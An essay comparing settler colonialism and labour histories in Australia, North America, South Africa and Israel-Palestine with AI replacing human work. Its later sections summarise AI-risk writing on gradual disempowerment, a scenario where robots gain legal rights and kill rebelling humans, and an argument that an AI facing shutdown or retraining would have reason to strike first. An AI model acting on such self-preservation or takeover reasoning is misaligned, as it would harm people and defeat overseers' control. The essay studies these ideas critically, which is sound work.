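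The Surplus People Project, a group of researchers who opposed the removals, estimated in 1983 that the government had moved about 3.5 million people since 1960. Abel, in *Long Run Effects of Forced Resettlement*, and the Apartheid Museum, in *The homelands*, both put the number who went to the homelands at about 3.5 million. This is too high, because the project's total included people moved under the Group Areas Act, which divided towns by race. Overcoming Apartheid's *Forced Removals* puts their number at over 860,000. Most were Indian or "Coloured", the official term for people of mixed descent, and they usually went to another part of the same city.

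The largest group in the estimate, about 1.1 million people, came from white-owned farms, and their removal best matches Wolfe's idea. Farmers had bought tractors and harvesters, and the government was abolishing the old arrangement in which black families worked for part of the year in return for land to farm themselves. According to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's report, P. W. Botha's government sometimes redrew a homeland's boundaries to include people instead of moving them.

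Machines explain only some of the removals. Abel thinks the government wanted to divide and marginalise the black population, and *Contextualising Apartheid at the End of Empire* connects the policy to the mass protests of the 1950s. The Apartheid Museum adds that white farmers bought the removed people's land at very low prices. But these motives also applied to useful workers, and the government let many of them stay. Black employment in industry grew during the 1960s while officials sent workers' wives, children and parents away. The state was exploiting some members of a family while removing others, so it had not switched from exploitation to removal.

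The workers who stayed had leverage. In early 1973, as many as 100,000 went on strike in and around Durban, mostly over low pay, and many won a pay rise because employers could not dismiss them all. In 1979 the government legalised Black trade unions, hoping to control them. But strikes could still fail, even in mining, the industry that relied most on Black labour. When some 300,000 miners stopped work for three weeks in 1987, the companies dismissed about 50,000 of them and conceded little.

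Township revolts, foreign sanctions and the end of the Cold War also helped to end apartheid. Its end protected people who had no leverage of their own. In 1994 the homelands became part of South Africa again, and the pensioners and widows whom officials had sent there could vote. About a third of South Africans who want work still cannot find it. A party that needs their votes cannot ignore them as an employer can, and the state pays social grants to more than a quarter of the population.

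### Palestinian workers in Israel

*Land, Labor and the Origins of the Israeli-Palestinian Conflict* (1989), by the Israeli sociologist Gershon Shafir, traces the Zionist settlers' quarrel over hiring Arabs back to its beginnings. In the late nineteenth century, Jewish farm owners in Palestine employed Arab workers to grow grapes and citrus. Arab workers could accept low wages because they often had a family plot to fall back on, but Jewish labourers who arrived after 1904 could not live on the same pay. The newcomers campaigned for the "conquest of labour", meaning that Jewish employers should hire only Jews. They tried to get by on the low wage, and then the Zionist movement recruited Jews from Yemen, whom it expected to work for less, but the owners kept hiring Arabs. The labourers therefore turned to settlements on land that the movement owned, where they could keep Arab workers out.

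In Shafir's account, Jewish workers' failure to compete with Palestinian workers over wages did more than ideology to push the labour movement towards a separate Jewish economy. *The World Turned Outside In* (Davies, 2023) uses the same history against Wolfe, who attributed settlers' success largely to a steady supply of migrants. In Palestine, cheap Arab labour held back the early settlements. Palestinian workers were in danger because they were so useful to employers that Jewish labourers could not compete with them.

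After Israel occupied the West Bank and Gaza in 1967, its employers again hired Palestinians on a large scale. By the late 1980s over 100,000, more than a third of the territories' workforce, worked in Israel, mostly on building sites and farms. They made up only about 7 per cent of Israel's workforce, so they depended on Israeli employers much more than Israel depended on them.

During the uprising that began in 1987, strikes and curfews made Palestinian labour unreliable. In 1993, after a series of killings of Israelis, the Israeli government closed the occupied territories and began admitting many more migrant workers, especially from Romania and Thailand. Permits for migrants rose from about 10,000 in 1993 to 100,000 in 1996, while the number of Palestinians working in Israel fell to roughly half its 1992 level.

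Wolfe thought in 2006 that the Palestinian territories were becoming less like South Africa's homelands, which supplied workers, and more like reservations, because Israel no longer needed Palestinian labour. His forecast was partly right. Israel's blockade of Gaza, which began in 2007, was close to the confinement he expected. But Israel had withdrawn some 8,000 settlers from Gaza in 2005, which does not fit a state seeking land. Israeli employers also went back to hiring Palestinians, and by 2022 about 193,000 worked in Israel and the settlements, according to the International Labour Organization's *The situation of workers of the occupied Arab territories* (2026).

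On 7 October 2023 Hamas led an attack from Gaza that killed almost 1,200 people, and Israel then barred nearly all Palestinian workers. The ILO's count of Palestinian workers in Israel fell to 31,000 in 2024 and recovered only to 44,000 in 2025, while unemployment in the West Bank rose from 13.1 per cent in 2022 to 31.4 per cent in 2024. By August 2026 Israel had a record 250,000 foreign workers and a ceiling of about 330,000, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces housing crisis due to reliance on foreign workers*. The newspaper counts only 20,000 Palestinian workers. The ILO's number is probably higher because it includes people without permits and Palestinians with Israeli identity cards.

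Employers still needed Palestinian workers. The ILO found that the number of Palestinians working in construction nearly doubled in 2025, partly because Israel was short of skilled builders. Ajyal's *Israel fails to make up for the absence of Palestinian workers* (2026) cites data shown to a parliamentary committee that one large infrastructure project needed about 5,000 workers but got only 370 foreign ones, and that about 44,000 foreign workers had left their workplaces in three years. Assaf Adiv of the Israeli workers' organisation Maan, in *The Construction Industry in Israel* (2026), thinks replacing Palestinian workers so quickly has made building sites more dangerous.

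Ministers accepted these costs. Israel National News' *Economy Minister* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the economy minister, Nir Barkat, opposed bringing Palestinian workers back and promised a higher quota for foreign workers. Wolfe expected a state to exclude people after it stopped needing their labour, but Israel decided to exclude Palestinians while it still needed their work, and then paid to find substitutes.

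Israel also took West Bank land faster after the workers lost their jobs. According to the ILO, settlers set up 7 new outposts in 2022 and 86 in 2025, and demolitions of Palestinian structures rose from 957 to 1,659 a year. But settlement homes passing a planning stage had already almost tripled in 2023, mostly before October, under a government that took office at the end of 2022. That government's politics, and then the war, explain the change at least as well as the loss of work does.

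The reported death toll in Gaza had passed 72,000 by April 2026. A United Nations commission of inquiry concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide there. Israel rejects this finding and says it was fighting Hamas. Only about 18,000 Gazans had permits to work in Israel before the war, so a sudden drop in demand for their labour cannot have caused it. At most, their small number meant that Israeli employers had little to lose from the war.

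### Whether Zionism is settler colonialism

The sociologist Areej Sabbagh-Khoury defends the comparison between Israel and settler colonies, which many people reject, in an essay for MERIP, a publisher of research on the Middle East. Early Zionists themselves spoke of colonisation, and they planned a permanent society in a country where Palestinians already lived. By 1948 they had acquired less than a tenth of the land, and war and statehood let them take much more. Sabbagh-Khoury does not deny that two national movements are in conflict, but she thinks the concept of settler colonialism explains how one of them came to control the other's land.

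The Israeli historian Benny Morris replies that colonialism means an imperial power taking and exploiting another country, whereas Jews were returning to one that Jews had once ruled. Other critics add that some Jews had always lived there and that no mother country sent the rest. Many arrived as refugees from Europe, and later from Arab countries, with nowhere to go back to. Some Palestinians also dislike the concept, because they fear that the word "indigenous" reduces their demand for a state to a demand for cultural rights. Yasser Arafat, who led the Palestine Liberation Organization, rejected the comparison with Native Americans because he did not think anyone could annihilate the Palestinians.

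The dispute is partly about definitions, and its outcome does not change the figures on Palestinian workers. If colonialism requires a mother country, Zionism fits badly, although Britain supported it for much of the period between 1917 and 1939. The usual definition of settler colonialism does not require one, and the separate settlements that Shafir studied fit that definition much better. An ancient connection to the country does not change what happened to the Arab tenants who lost their farms, but it gives Israelis a kind of claim that British settlers in Kenya never had. Rashid Khalidi, a Palestinian American historian, holds that Zionism is both a national movement and settler colonialism.

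### What counts as surplus

In 2016 Wolfe and the literary scholar David Lloyd extended the argument to the whole world, writing that automation was creating a population that capitalism could not use and that governments were increasingly managing it with methods from settler colonies. Davies objects that this misuses Marx's idea of surplus population. For Marx, people without steady work could still be very useful to employers, because workers who are easy to replace cannot ask for much. Wolfe, by contrast, had thought of natives in a settler colony as people the economy would never need.

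Davies adds that in settler colonialism the surplus population was originally the settlers. Europe had no work for them, and many went on to earn some of the highest wages in the world. Today's urban poor have no empty or conquered country to go to, and their numbers grow mainly because of births in the cities. They also pay high rents for tiny plots in slums, so landlords profit when they stay. Wakefield, by contrast, planned to raise the price of colonial land because it was so cheap that settlers could buy their own instead of working for wages.

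His objection is right, and it helps explain why losing work has had such different results. Canada could grow wheat on the prairies only if the Cree stopped using them, but a slum landlord loses money when his tenants leave. Palestinians whom Israel has shut out can still be surplus in Marx's sense. The ILO estimates that the number of them working without permits rose by 59 per cent in 2025, to 18,300, and these workers have no legal protection if an employer cheats them.

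Davies also complains that Wolfe's followers often treat elimination as the settlers' aim, when Wolfe first described it as a way to get land. If Wolfe's first version is correct, people whose work nobody needs are in most danger where somebody powerful wants the land they live on. Elsewhere they are more likely to face poverty and neglect, which can also kill them but don't require anyone to remove them.

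### What protected people

The Canadian prairies are the clearest case of exploitation giving way to elimination. Eastern North America after 1815 also supports the idea, though settlers would have wanted that land anyway. South Africa partly supports it, because the state removed people it openly called superfluous but kept using their relatives' labour. The Northern Territory is evidence against it. Israel's treatment of Palestinian workers shows that a state can deliberately end its dependence on a people's labour, so workers' leverage is less secure than it looks while they are still employed.

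Legal rights did little where nobody enforced them. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee country, but the government removed the Cherokee six years later. Land titles did not always give lasting protection either. Native families lost many of the plots they held under the Dawes Act, whereas nobody can sell land granted under Australia's Aboriginal Land Rights (Northern Territory) Act 1976.

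Having the vote protected people better than being useful as workers did, at least where a government could not easily take the vote away. Palestinian citizens of Israel are about a fifth of its population. They lived under military rule until 1966 and still face discrimination, but they did not need permits to keep working after October 2023. Palestinians in the West Bank cannot vote in Israeli elections, and most of those who worked in Israel lost their jobs within weeks. Aboriginal people were too few to win by votes alone, so they needed allies, who were fairly dependable in the 1970s. The Great Lakes nations had relied on Britain, which stopped supporting them when it wanted peace.

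Most of the groups that did best won these protections before their labour lost its value or soon afterwards. The Gurindji walked off Wave Hill two years before the equal wage made it cheaper to dismiss them, and black South Africans won the vote while the mines and factories still depended on their labour. The Cherokee went to court after Britain and Spain had left, when no military power had a reason to support them.

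## Whether AI exploits people or makes them unnecessary

Most writers who compare artificial intelligence with colonialism have exploitation colonies in mind. They argue that AI companies live off people's data and cheap labour, much as the East India Company lived off Bengal's peasants. Some researchers who study the dangers of AI worry instead that employers and governments may soon need hardly anyone. They seldom mention colonies, but their scenario is closer to colonial Victoria, where graziers could run sheep without Aboriginal workers.

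The two groups often have different technology in mind. Much of the writing about exploitation dates from before 2023, when companies mostly used AI to recommend videos, recognise faces and sort applications. The argument about replacement concerns *AI agents*, programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction, such as writing software or placing a company's orders. Such agents were in wide use by late 2026.

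### Data and the people who label it

*Data colonialism* means the mass collection of data about people's lives for profit. In *Making data colonialism liveable* (2019), the media scholars Couldry and Mejias insist that they do not use "colonialism" as a metaphor. From about 1500, European empires took land, minerals and labour and came to treat the taking as normal. Couldry and Mejias think companies now do the same with everyday life.

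In Couldry and Mejias's account, people move their friendships, shopping and jobs onto websites and apps whose owners record what users do. The law tends to treat these records as if they had belonged to nobody before a company collected them. Companies then combine the records and use them to sell advertising, match buyers with sellers or supervise workers. Couldry and Mejias include credit agencies, warehouses and taxi apps as well as social media, so they disagree with critics who blame a few badly behaved firms. They also reject the slogan that data is the new oil, because data about a friendship, unlike oil in the ground, does not exist until someone sets up software to record it.

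Treating data as ownerless resembles *terra nullius*, but the people who lose data do not lose what Aboriginal people lost. A woman can still walk to work after a company records her route, whereas the sheep in Victoria ate the plants that people there lived on. The company also wants her to keep making the trip so that it can keep collecting data. She is more like a peasant paying land revenue than someone whom settlers have driven off, because nobody who profits from her data would gain by getting rid of her. Couldry and Mejias kept this view after chatbots arrived. The Berkman Klein Center (2024) quotes their description of a social order for "the appropriation of human life" through data.

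Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), two of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind, pay more attention to labour in *Decolonial AI*. They use the term *algorithmic coloniality* for colonial patterns of power that continue through algorithms. Many AI systems learn from examples that people have labelled by hand, for instance by marking pedestrians in street photographs. Many of these "ghost workers" live in former colonies and earn very little. Mohamed and colleagues grant that the work can also bring flexible hours and some economic development.

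They add that companies test unfinished systems on people with weak legal protection. One of their examples is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that worked on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017. They present this work as practice for campaigns in the United States and Britain, but the Kenyan election came after the company's best-known American campaign, in 2016.

The journalist Karen Hao has reported on data workers for years. Her 2022 MIT Technology Review series, which opens with *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order*, describes how labelling firms recruited Venezuelans during their country's economic collapse. Her book *Empire of AI* (2025) describes how Kenyans earned less than four dollars an hour reading accounts of violence and child abuse so that OpenAI could build a filter to block such material.

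Hao wrote in 2022 that the AI industry did not seek to capture land as the conquistadors had. Mollema (2024), in *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, puts more weight on physical resources, counting minerals and energy as well as data among the things "AI colonialism" extracts. But he too describes extraction, not the building of a new society in place of an old one.

If these writers are right, people have some leverage, because AI companies would lose something if people stopped cooperating. Couldry and Mejias doubt that one person achieves much by deleting an app, and one Bengali peasant could not have achieved much by refusing to pay either. Groups have done better. Hao's series ends with an Indigenous couple in New Zealand who were taking back control of their community's data to help revive the Māori language. In 2023 American film and television writers struck for nearly five months and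 won a rule that studios cannot make them use AI.

### People who teach their replacements

AI systems learned most of what they can do from things people wrote, drew and labelled. *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"* (2023) cites a description of intelligent systems as replaying human judgments, and argues that calling an AI a collaborator hides the people who made those judgments. It compares this with the Dutch "cultivation system" in Indonesia, which made farmers grow sugar and coffee instead of food and caused widespread hunger. On this view, a company that uses an AI agent to draft a contract is still living off the work of the lawyers who wrote the contracts the agent learned from.

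In an interview with bianet, the environmental writer Larry Lohmann goes further and argues that AI can never replace living workers. Karl Marx called machines "dead labour", meaning past work stored in a thing. He thought that profit comes from paying workers less than the value they add, while a machine only passes on the value it cost to make. On this view, an economy without workers would have no profits, so Lohmann concludes that capital will always need living labour as well as dead labour.

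Most economists reject Marx's theory of value, but the argument has a problem even if the theory is right. A single company still gains by replacing its workers before its competitors do, and it has no reason to keep them on for the sake of capitalism as a whole. Someone who owned automatic mines, farms and factories could also have all the goods he wanted without hiring anybody, so it is not clear why it would matter to him if he made no profit in Marx's sense.

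The comparison with peasants also becomes less apt over time, because a landlord in Java needed the farmers again at the next harvest, while a company has to copy a lawyer's old contracts only once. Settler colonies are a closer parallel. Once settlers had learned from native people how to grow local crops or cross unfamiliar country, they did not need to learn it again.

So exploitation may be how people become unnecessary. Whether that happens depends on how long AI companies need new human examples, which nobody knows. These companies used to hire people mainly to label pictures, and now they also pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and grade harder material. But they also train models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers software can check, which takes far fewer people.

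### Gradual disempowerment

The fullest argument that AI will make people unnecessary is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). Most earlier AI warnings were about a sudden takeover or a deliberate attack. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control of their societies without either, because institutions stop depending on them.

Kulveit and colleagues ask why economies, states and cultures give people a good part of what they want. Part of the answer is that people push for it by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. The rest is that these systems depend on people. Employers need workers, shops need customers with wages, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence may matter more than voting, and say that people overlook it because "we have never seen its absence".

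AI could end the dependence on human labor. Earlier machines took over single tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work that machines could not do. If AI can do nearly all mental work, it can do the new jobs as well. A firm that keeps people in charge may lose to one that does not. AI systems are also quick to copy, and their owners pay no payroll taxes or minimum wage for them. Once people expect AI to take over an occupation, fewer of them train for it and fewer employers pay for training, which makes the takeover easier.

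In the paper's simplified model, wages rise at first, while people still do the tasks that AI cannot, then collapse before AI can do every task.

Kulveit and colleagues then turn to consumer spending, which accounts for about 70 per cent of spending in the American economy. Most consumers earn what they spend by working. If that income shrinks, companies will produce less for people and more for whoever is still buying, including AI-run businesses. In the milder outcome, which they call *relative disempowerment*, people live comfortably on dividends or state payments but decide very little. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so food might become unaffordable while entertainment costs almost nothing.

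The argument about states is similar. The sociologist Charles Tilly held that rulers became more responsive to their subjects because they needed them to pay taxes and serve in the military. A government that taxes AI companies needs a productive population less, and one with automated police and weapons does not have to worry that its soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. People might keep voting while officials relied on AI systems to draft and apply laws that hardly anyone could understand.

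Cultures have also depended on people simply to survive. An ideology that killed off its believers used to die with them, but AI systems could go on spreading it. The paper briefly discusses colonised people in this context. It cites the Indigenous peoples of North America as an example of relative disempowerment, because their artists now have better tools and larger audiences than before, while their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them.

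The obvious remedies could make matters worse. If a government replaces lost wages with payments, people come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Companies that profit from AI can spend some of the money lobbying against restrictions. All this could happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Wolfe likewise described elimination as a tendency of institutions rather than anyone's plan. Kulveit and colleagues write that no one has a concrete and plausible way to stop this from happening with AI.

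The paper is wrong that nobody has seen such dependence disappear. By 1860 Aboriginal people in Victoria lived under an economy and a government that could run almost entirely without them, and they fared about as badly as the argument predicts. This is better evidence for the paper's case than its example of Indigenous artists. But Aboriginal people had never had a say in the colonial government, whereas most people who might lose their jobs to AI can vote.

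Kulveit and colleagues' argument is weakest on what happens to the vote. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend more on them than on almost anyone else, because they vote. South Africa's unemployed kept the vote and got social grants. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these groups live in states that still depend on most of their citizens, so a government could not easily abolish elections just to end pensioners' influence. That is a reasonable answer, but it means the historical cases cover only states that stopped needing some of their people, since no state has stopped needing nearly all of them.

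### A robot economy

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) presents a similar argument as a story. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician, wrote it to answer people who ask how AI could kill everyone. They offer several scenarios as outcomes to avoid, not as forecasts. In the scenario about replacement, nobody sets out to kill humanity.

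It begins with AI handling business letters in 2026 and humanoid robots becoming common from 2027. People grow fond of the robots, and some countries give them legal rights. In 2030 robots start joining the workforce as legal persons with their own earnings, and soon they make and buy most of the economy's output. They also outnumber human voters. Landowners find that solar panels and other equipment for machines pay better than crops, so they stop growing food, and within a few years most people starve. Some people rebel, and the machines kill them "as pests".

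The part about farmland closely resembles grazing in Victoria, which also left people hungry whether or not a particular grazier meant to harm them. Critch and Tsimerman classify the deaths as unintentional, which fits the starvation but not the killing of the rebels.

The story depends most on the legal changes in the middle. Settlers arrived backed by their own government, but these robots get property and votes from human legislatures, which could refuse. Critch and Tsimerman make the legal changes a little more believable by having people see the robots as friends and having many robots argue for their own rights because their makers trained them to. Even so, voters would have to keep agreeing long after they could see they were becoming a minority.

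### States that live on oil

A government that sells oil can fund itself without taxing its people much. Political scientists call a country with such a government a *rentier state*, and several writers think it shows how governments might behave once AI produces most of the wealth. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine named their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse* after the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to stay poor and badly governed. They argue that powerful people invest in schools, health and roads partly because productive workers make them richer, and that AI would remove this reason.

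Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, make the same comparison and work out what it means for taxes. They use a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing work:

maximum labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly the taxable labour base responds to tax. Suppose ε is 0.5. If owners get 40 per cent of income, taxes on work can raise at most about 46 per cent of GDP. If owners get 90 per cent, the limit is less than 10 per cent, far below what governments in most rich countries spend.

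Irwin and colleagues therefore propose a tax on AI use. Companies already charge for AI by the *token*, a short piece of text, and the government would add a percentage to the customer's bill. They want governments to pass it before those governments lose their reason to look after citizens. This fits the histories of the Gurindji and black South Africans, who won protections before their work lost its value or soon afterwards.

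The same paper also borrows Korinek and Lockwood's distinction between a first stage, in which AI does much of the work but people are still the main consumers, and a second, in which AI systems also consume resources on a large scale. Oil states are a guide only to the first stage, because oil is not a consumer. Critch and Tsimerman's robots belong to the second, which Irwin and colleagues leave aside as the most extreme forecast.

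The comparison needs care even for the first stage. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where citizens get free schooling and health care, and many have government jobs. In Qatar, foreigners do most of the work. Citizens are only about a tenth of the population and are among the richest people in the world, but they have little say in how the ruling family governs. Qatar is a good example of relative disempowerment, but a poor one of people suffering because nobody needs their labour.

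It is also uncertain whether oil makes governments less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) used data going back to 1800 and found that countries did not generally become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that oil had held back democracy since the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies. If they are right, oil's effect on democracy depends heavily on whether the state controls the income.

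### Immigrants, mercenaries or settlers

The historian Yuval Noah Harari compared AIs with immigrants in a January 2026 talk at Davos, transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). People who dislike immigration say immigrants take jobs, change the culture and may be disloyal. Harari was not sure this was true of human immigrants, but he thought it would be true of AIs. He expected most of them to serve a company or government in the United States or China. He said every country would have to decide whether to recognise AIs as legal persons, able to own property and go to court.

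By the usual distinction, migrants join an existing political order, while settlers bring their own. An AI tutor that follows French law and a French school's rules would be a kind of migrant, although it has no wages and cannot leave, which makes it more like the indentured workers whom Veracini counts as outsiders. If it serves the interests of its owner in California, it is more like an East India Company official. In much of what Harari describes, as in this second case, foreign companies earn money from a country through agents who will never belong to it, which is close to data colonialism.

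Legal personhood alone would not make AIs settlers, since companies, some rivers in New Zealand and some gods in India are already legal persons. Harari pointed out that people make decisions for these, whereas AIs could make their own. He imagined AI persons running corporations without human shareholders and inventing financial products too complicated for anyone to regulate. They would then be setting the rules people had to live by, as settlers do, even if the only change in the law had been to make them persons.

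He also told the story of Vortigern, a king of the Britons who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight his northern enemies. They won, noticed that the country was rich and weak, and took it. Harari called this part myth and part history. Gretzinger and colleagues (2022) found that people buried in early medieval eastern and southern England got about three-quarters of their ancestry from across the North Sea, and that both women and men had migrated. So a large migration probably mattered more than a mutiny. But the story still shows that invited workers can become settlers, and that their status on arrival may not indicate whether they will.

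### Wolfe's distinction and AI agents

Wolfe died in 2016, and no published work seems to address whether AI agents would exploit people or eliminate them in his sense. Some works come close. E-International Relations' *The Silicon Conquistadors* quotes Henry Kissinger and his co-authors comparing the arrival of AI to that of the conquistadors, and warns that people may become "a subjugated species". But the conquistadors in Mexico and Peru subjugated people largely to live off their work, which is exploitation. *Robots Behaving Badly* (2026) connects AI with settler colonialism, but it is about AI's place in existing settler societies.

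Wolfe himself came closest in *Settler colonial logics and the neoliberal regime* (2016), an essay on automation he wrote with David Lloyd. In a passage Davies quotes, they grant that capitalism produced the people automation makes surplus, whereas natives had been outside capitalism, but they say both groups get in the way of its expansion. Davies thinks the controls they describe, such as confining people to marked-off districts, come more from exploitation colonies than from settler ones. Their comparison also leaves out the newcomers, because they treat automation as something capitalists do rather than as a population of its own.

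Applying Wolfe's distinction to AI agents extends his theory to a case he did not consider. In his account, settlers came to stay and grew in number, wanted the land more than the natives' work, and built their own society on it. AI companies can already run millions of copies of an agent, and few people expect them to stop. But the companies still mostly want data, skilled work and payment from everyone else. They also want land and electricity for data centres, but mainly to sell services to people. Agents have no society of their own, because nearly all of them work for a human owner or customer.

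On these criteria the AI industry of 2026 looks more like a trading company than a settler colony, so Couldry, Mejias and Hao describe the present better than Kulveit and colleagues do. The industry would move towards replacement if AI agents did most of the work and their owners earned more by supplying other AI businesses than by supplying people. Relative disempowerment could then count as elimination even if everyone was well fed, because Wolfe's definition requires only that a people cease to exist as a separate society with a claim to its land, and he counted citizenship and assimilation among the means. But people who still held their property and could vote to take back control would not have been eliminated in this sense.

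### What has happened to workers so far

The job market for young workers offers an early sign that employers may need fewer people. Irwin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and others, which found that job prospects worsened for people starting out in occupations exposed to AI but held steady for experienced workers. Companies may be giving AI the simpler tasks on which beginners used to learn. If so, companies still need skilled people but are training fewer of them, much as Kulveit and colleagues expect.

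Irwin and colleagues do not think mass unemployment is certain. They also worry about a repeat of the early Industrial Revolution in Britain, when output per worker rose quickly for about forty years from 1790 while real wages stagnated. Power looms displaced hand-weavers, and workers had too little bargaining power to claim a share of the gains.

Yet factory owners in those decades needed many workers, including children, and could still pay them little. Pay can therefore stay low for a long time without people becoming unnecessary. The displaced workers eventually found jobs in the new factories, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that AI will leave people new work of that kind.

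The share of American income that goes to workers' pay and benefits has been declining, with interruptions, since about 1970, long before AI could have had much to do with it. Kulveit and colleagues, however, put labour's share at about 60 per cent and describe it as stable for over a century.

Workers' share of income could fall because employers need fewer people, or because they need just as many but pay them a smaller share of what they produce, which is exploitation in the ordinary Marxist sense. Job numbers and hours worked can help distinguish the two, but they are of little use for predicting what comes next. In Kulveit and colleagues' model, people are still working and earning more than ever shortly before their wages collapse.

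## Where the comparison between settlers and AI agents holds and fails

Economists have a reason to expect people to keep some work even if AI became better at every task. In 1817 David Ricardo argued that two countries can both gain from trade even if one produces everything more cheaply. His principle of *comparative advantage* depends on what each side gives up by doing a job itself.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) illustrates comparative advantage with a lawyer, Alice, who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, while Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. But that half hour would cost Alice $500 in fees, so she hires Betty. An AI that could be designing drugs might leave the taxes to a person for the same reason.

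Colonists and native people also had reasons to trade, and often did, so colonial history gives some evidence of how well trade protects the weaker side.

### Trade between unequal parties

In late 2025 Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, published a web tool that divides work between ten people and ten AIs. It shows that even when the AIs are far better at everything, the group produces the most if the people do some of the work. Critics objected that this gave no reason to feel safe around very powerful AI. According to *On Comparative Advantage & AGI*, Krier himself had said that comparative advantage was not enough to make sure people flourish.

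The critics noted that the tool fixes the number of AIs at ten, while a company can run as many as its chips allow. One also wrote that colonists had not traded much with Native Americans and had often found it more profitable to take what they wanted. A reader objected that trade had been intensive and widespread, citing furs, deerskins, large purchases of land, and wampum, the shell beads that were once legal money in Massachusetts. The critic replied that the trade was still small compared with the theft.

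The reader was right that native nations traded with settlers, but nations that traded for generations lost their land anyway, which makes comparative advantage look less protective. The Choctaw lost some of their land through debts to the traders. Under Ricardo's principle, both sides can gain more from trading than from leaving each other alone, but the stronger side may still gain more by taking what the other has.

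Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks humans would trade with ants if they could talk to them. She is responding to people who expect AI to ignore or kill humans, and who often say that humans don't trade with ants. Ants could clean pipes, mend cracks and leave a kitchen when asked. By her rough estimate, a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of sugar a day. People can't tell ants what to do or hold them to an agreement, but AI can talk to people. In the dispute over Krier's tool, another reader made a similar point, that if mosquitoes could keep a bargain, giving them stored blood might be cheaper than wiping them out. On this view, trade usually fails because the two sides cannot coordinate, more than because their power is unequal.

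Colonial history counts against this as a general rule. Colonists and native people had interpreters, and the United States ratified more than 350 treaties with native nations. The Cherokee sent delegations to Washington. They could coordinate with the government, but they could not make it keep its promises once settlers wanted the land and no other power would step in.

The reader who wrote about mosquitoes also said that anyone who predicts extermination must show that it would be cheaper than trade. This is a fair demand. In the colonies, removal was often cheaper in the long run, because a government paid for it once and settlers earned money from the land every year afterwards.

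### When work cannot pay for a living

Two sides can gain from trade even if one of them cannot live on what it earns. Suppose, for example, that land, energy and other resources come in units. With one unit, an AI can make 50 meals or 1,000 translations a day. A person can make 2 meals or 1 translation a day.

The AI gives up 20 translations for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only half of one, so the person has a comparative advantage in cooking. If he cooks 2 meals for the AI's owner, the AI can cook 2 fewer and produce 40 more translations. The owner could give him 30 of them and keep 10, which would leave both better off. The person would get 30 translations for a day's work instead of the 1 he could have made himself.

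But suppose a person needs 0.1 unit to stay alive for a day. An AI could make 5 meals with that, so whoever owns the 0.1 unit will want at least 5 meals for it. The person's work is worth only 2 meals, because an AI's owner will not pay him more for cooking than it would cost to have the AI cook. He gains from trade but still cannot buy the 0.1 unit he needs to live.

Someone who owns 0.2 of a unit can let an AI use it and earn 10 meals a day. He needs 5 for his own upkeep, so he has 5 left without doing any work. If AI becomes ten times as productive, the owner is far better off, but a person with nothing except his labour falls further behind.

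| Meals an AI makes from one unit | Value of a day's work | Income from owning 0.2 unit | Cost of a person's upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 meals | 10 meals | 5 meals |
| 500 | 2 meals | 100 meals | 50 meals |

Barnett (2025) uses a standard economic model to reach a similar conclusion in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. If AI can do all human work and land stays scarce, growing numbers of AIs could push up the price of land until a worker's wage no longer buys enough food. He guesses that wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within twenty years and a two-in-three chance within a century. He does not predict mass starvation, because people could live on dividends, state benefits or charity.

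*On Comparative Advantage & AGI* points out that comparative advantage already applies to everyone, yet about a billion people in Africa cannot afford a healthy diet. It also mentions horses, whose numbers in Europe have fallen by about 90 per cent since 1890. Horses are a weaker comparison because they never owned land or voted.

Customers may also prefer a person for some jobs even when a machine could do them. *What Will Remain for People to Do* counts such preferences among the reasons to expect some paid work to survive. Sport and live music are likely examples. But most ticket buyers need an income too. If wages collapsed, these jobs would depend on customers who still had money from property or the state.

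The Osage of Oklahoma lived on property in this way. In 1906 they kept common ownership of the oil under their reservation, and by the 1920s they were among the richest people in the world, though the oil companies did not need their labour. In 1921 Congress put many of them under guardians, usually local white men, who controlled their spending and often stole from them. White neighbours murdered at least two dozen Osage, in many cases to inherit their shares of the oil money. In 1925 Congress stopped outsiders from inheriting shares from people who were at least half Osage. Property could support people whose labour nobody needed, but only if the law protected both the people and the property.

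### Letting AI systems own things

Salib and Goldstein also rely on trade, but they think it requires a change in the law. Companies currently own AI systems and can switch off or retrain any whose goals they dislike. A capable system with its own goals would therefore have a reason to attack first, and people who knew this would have a reason to act before it did.

Their model is a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

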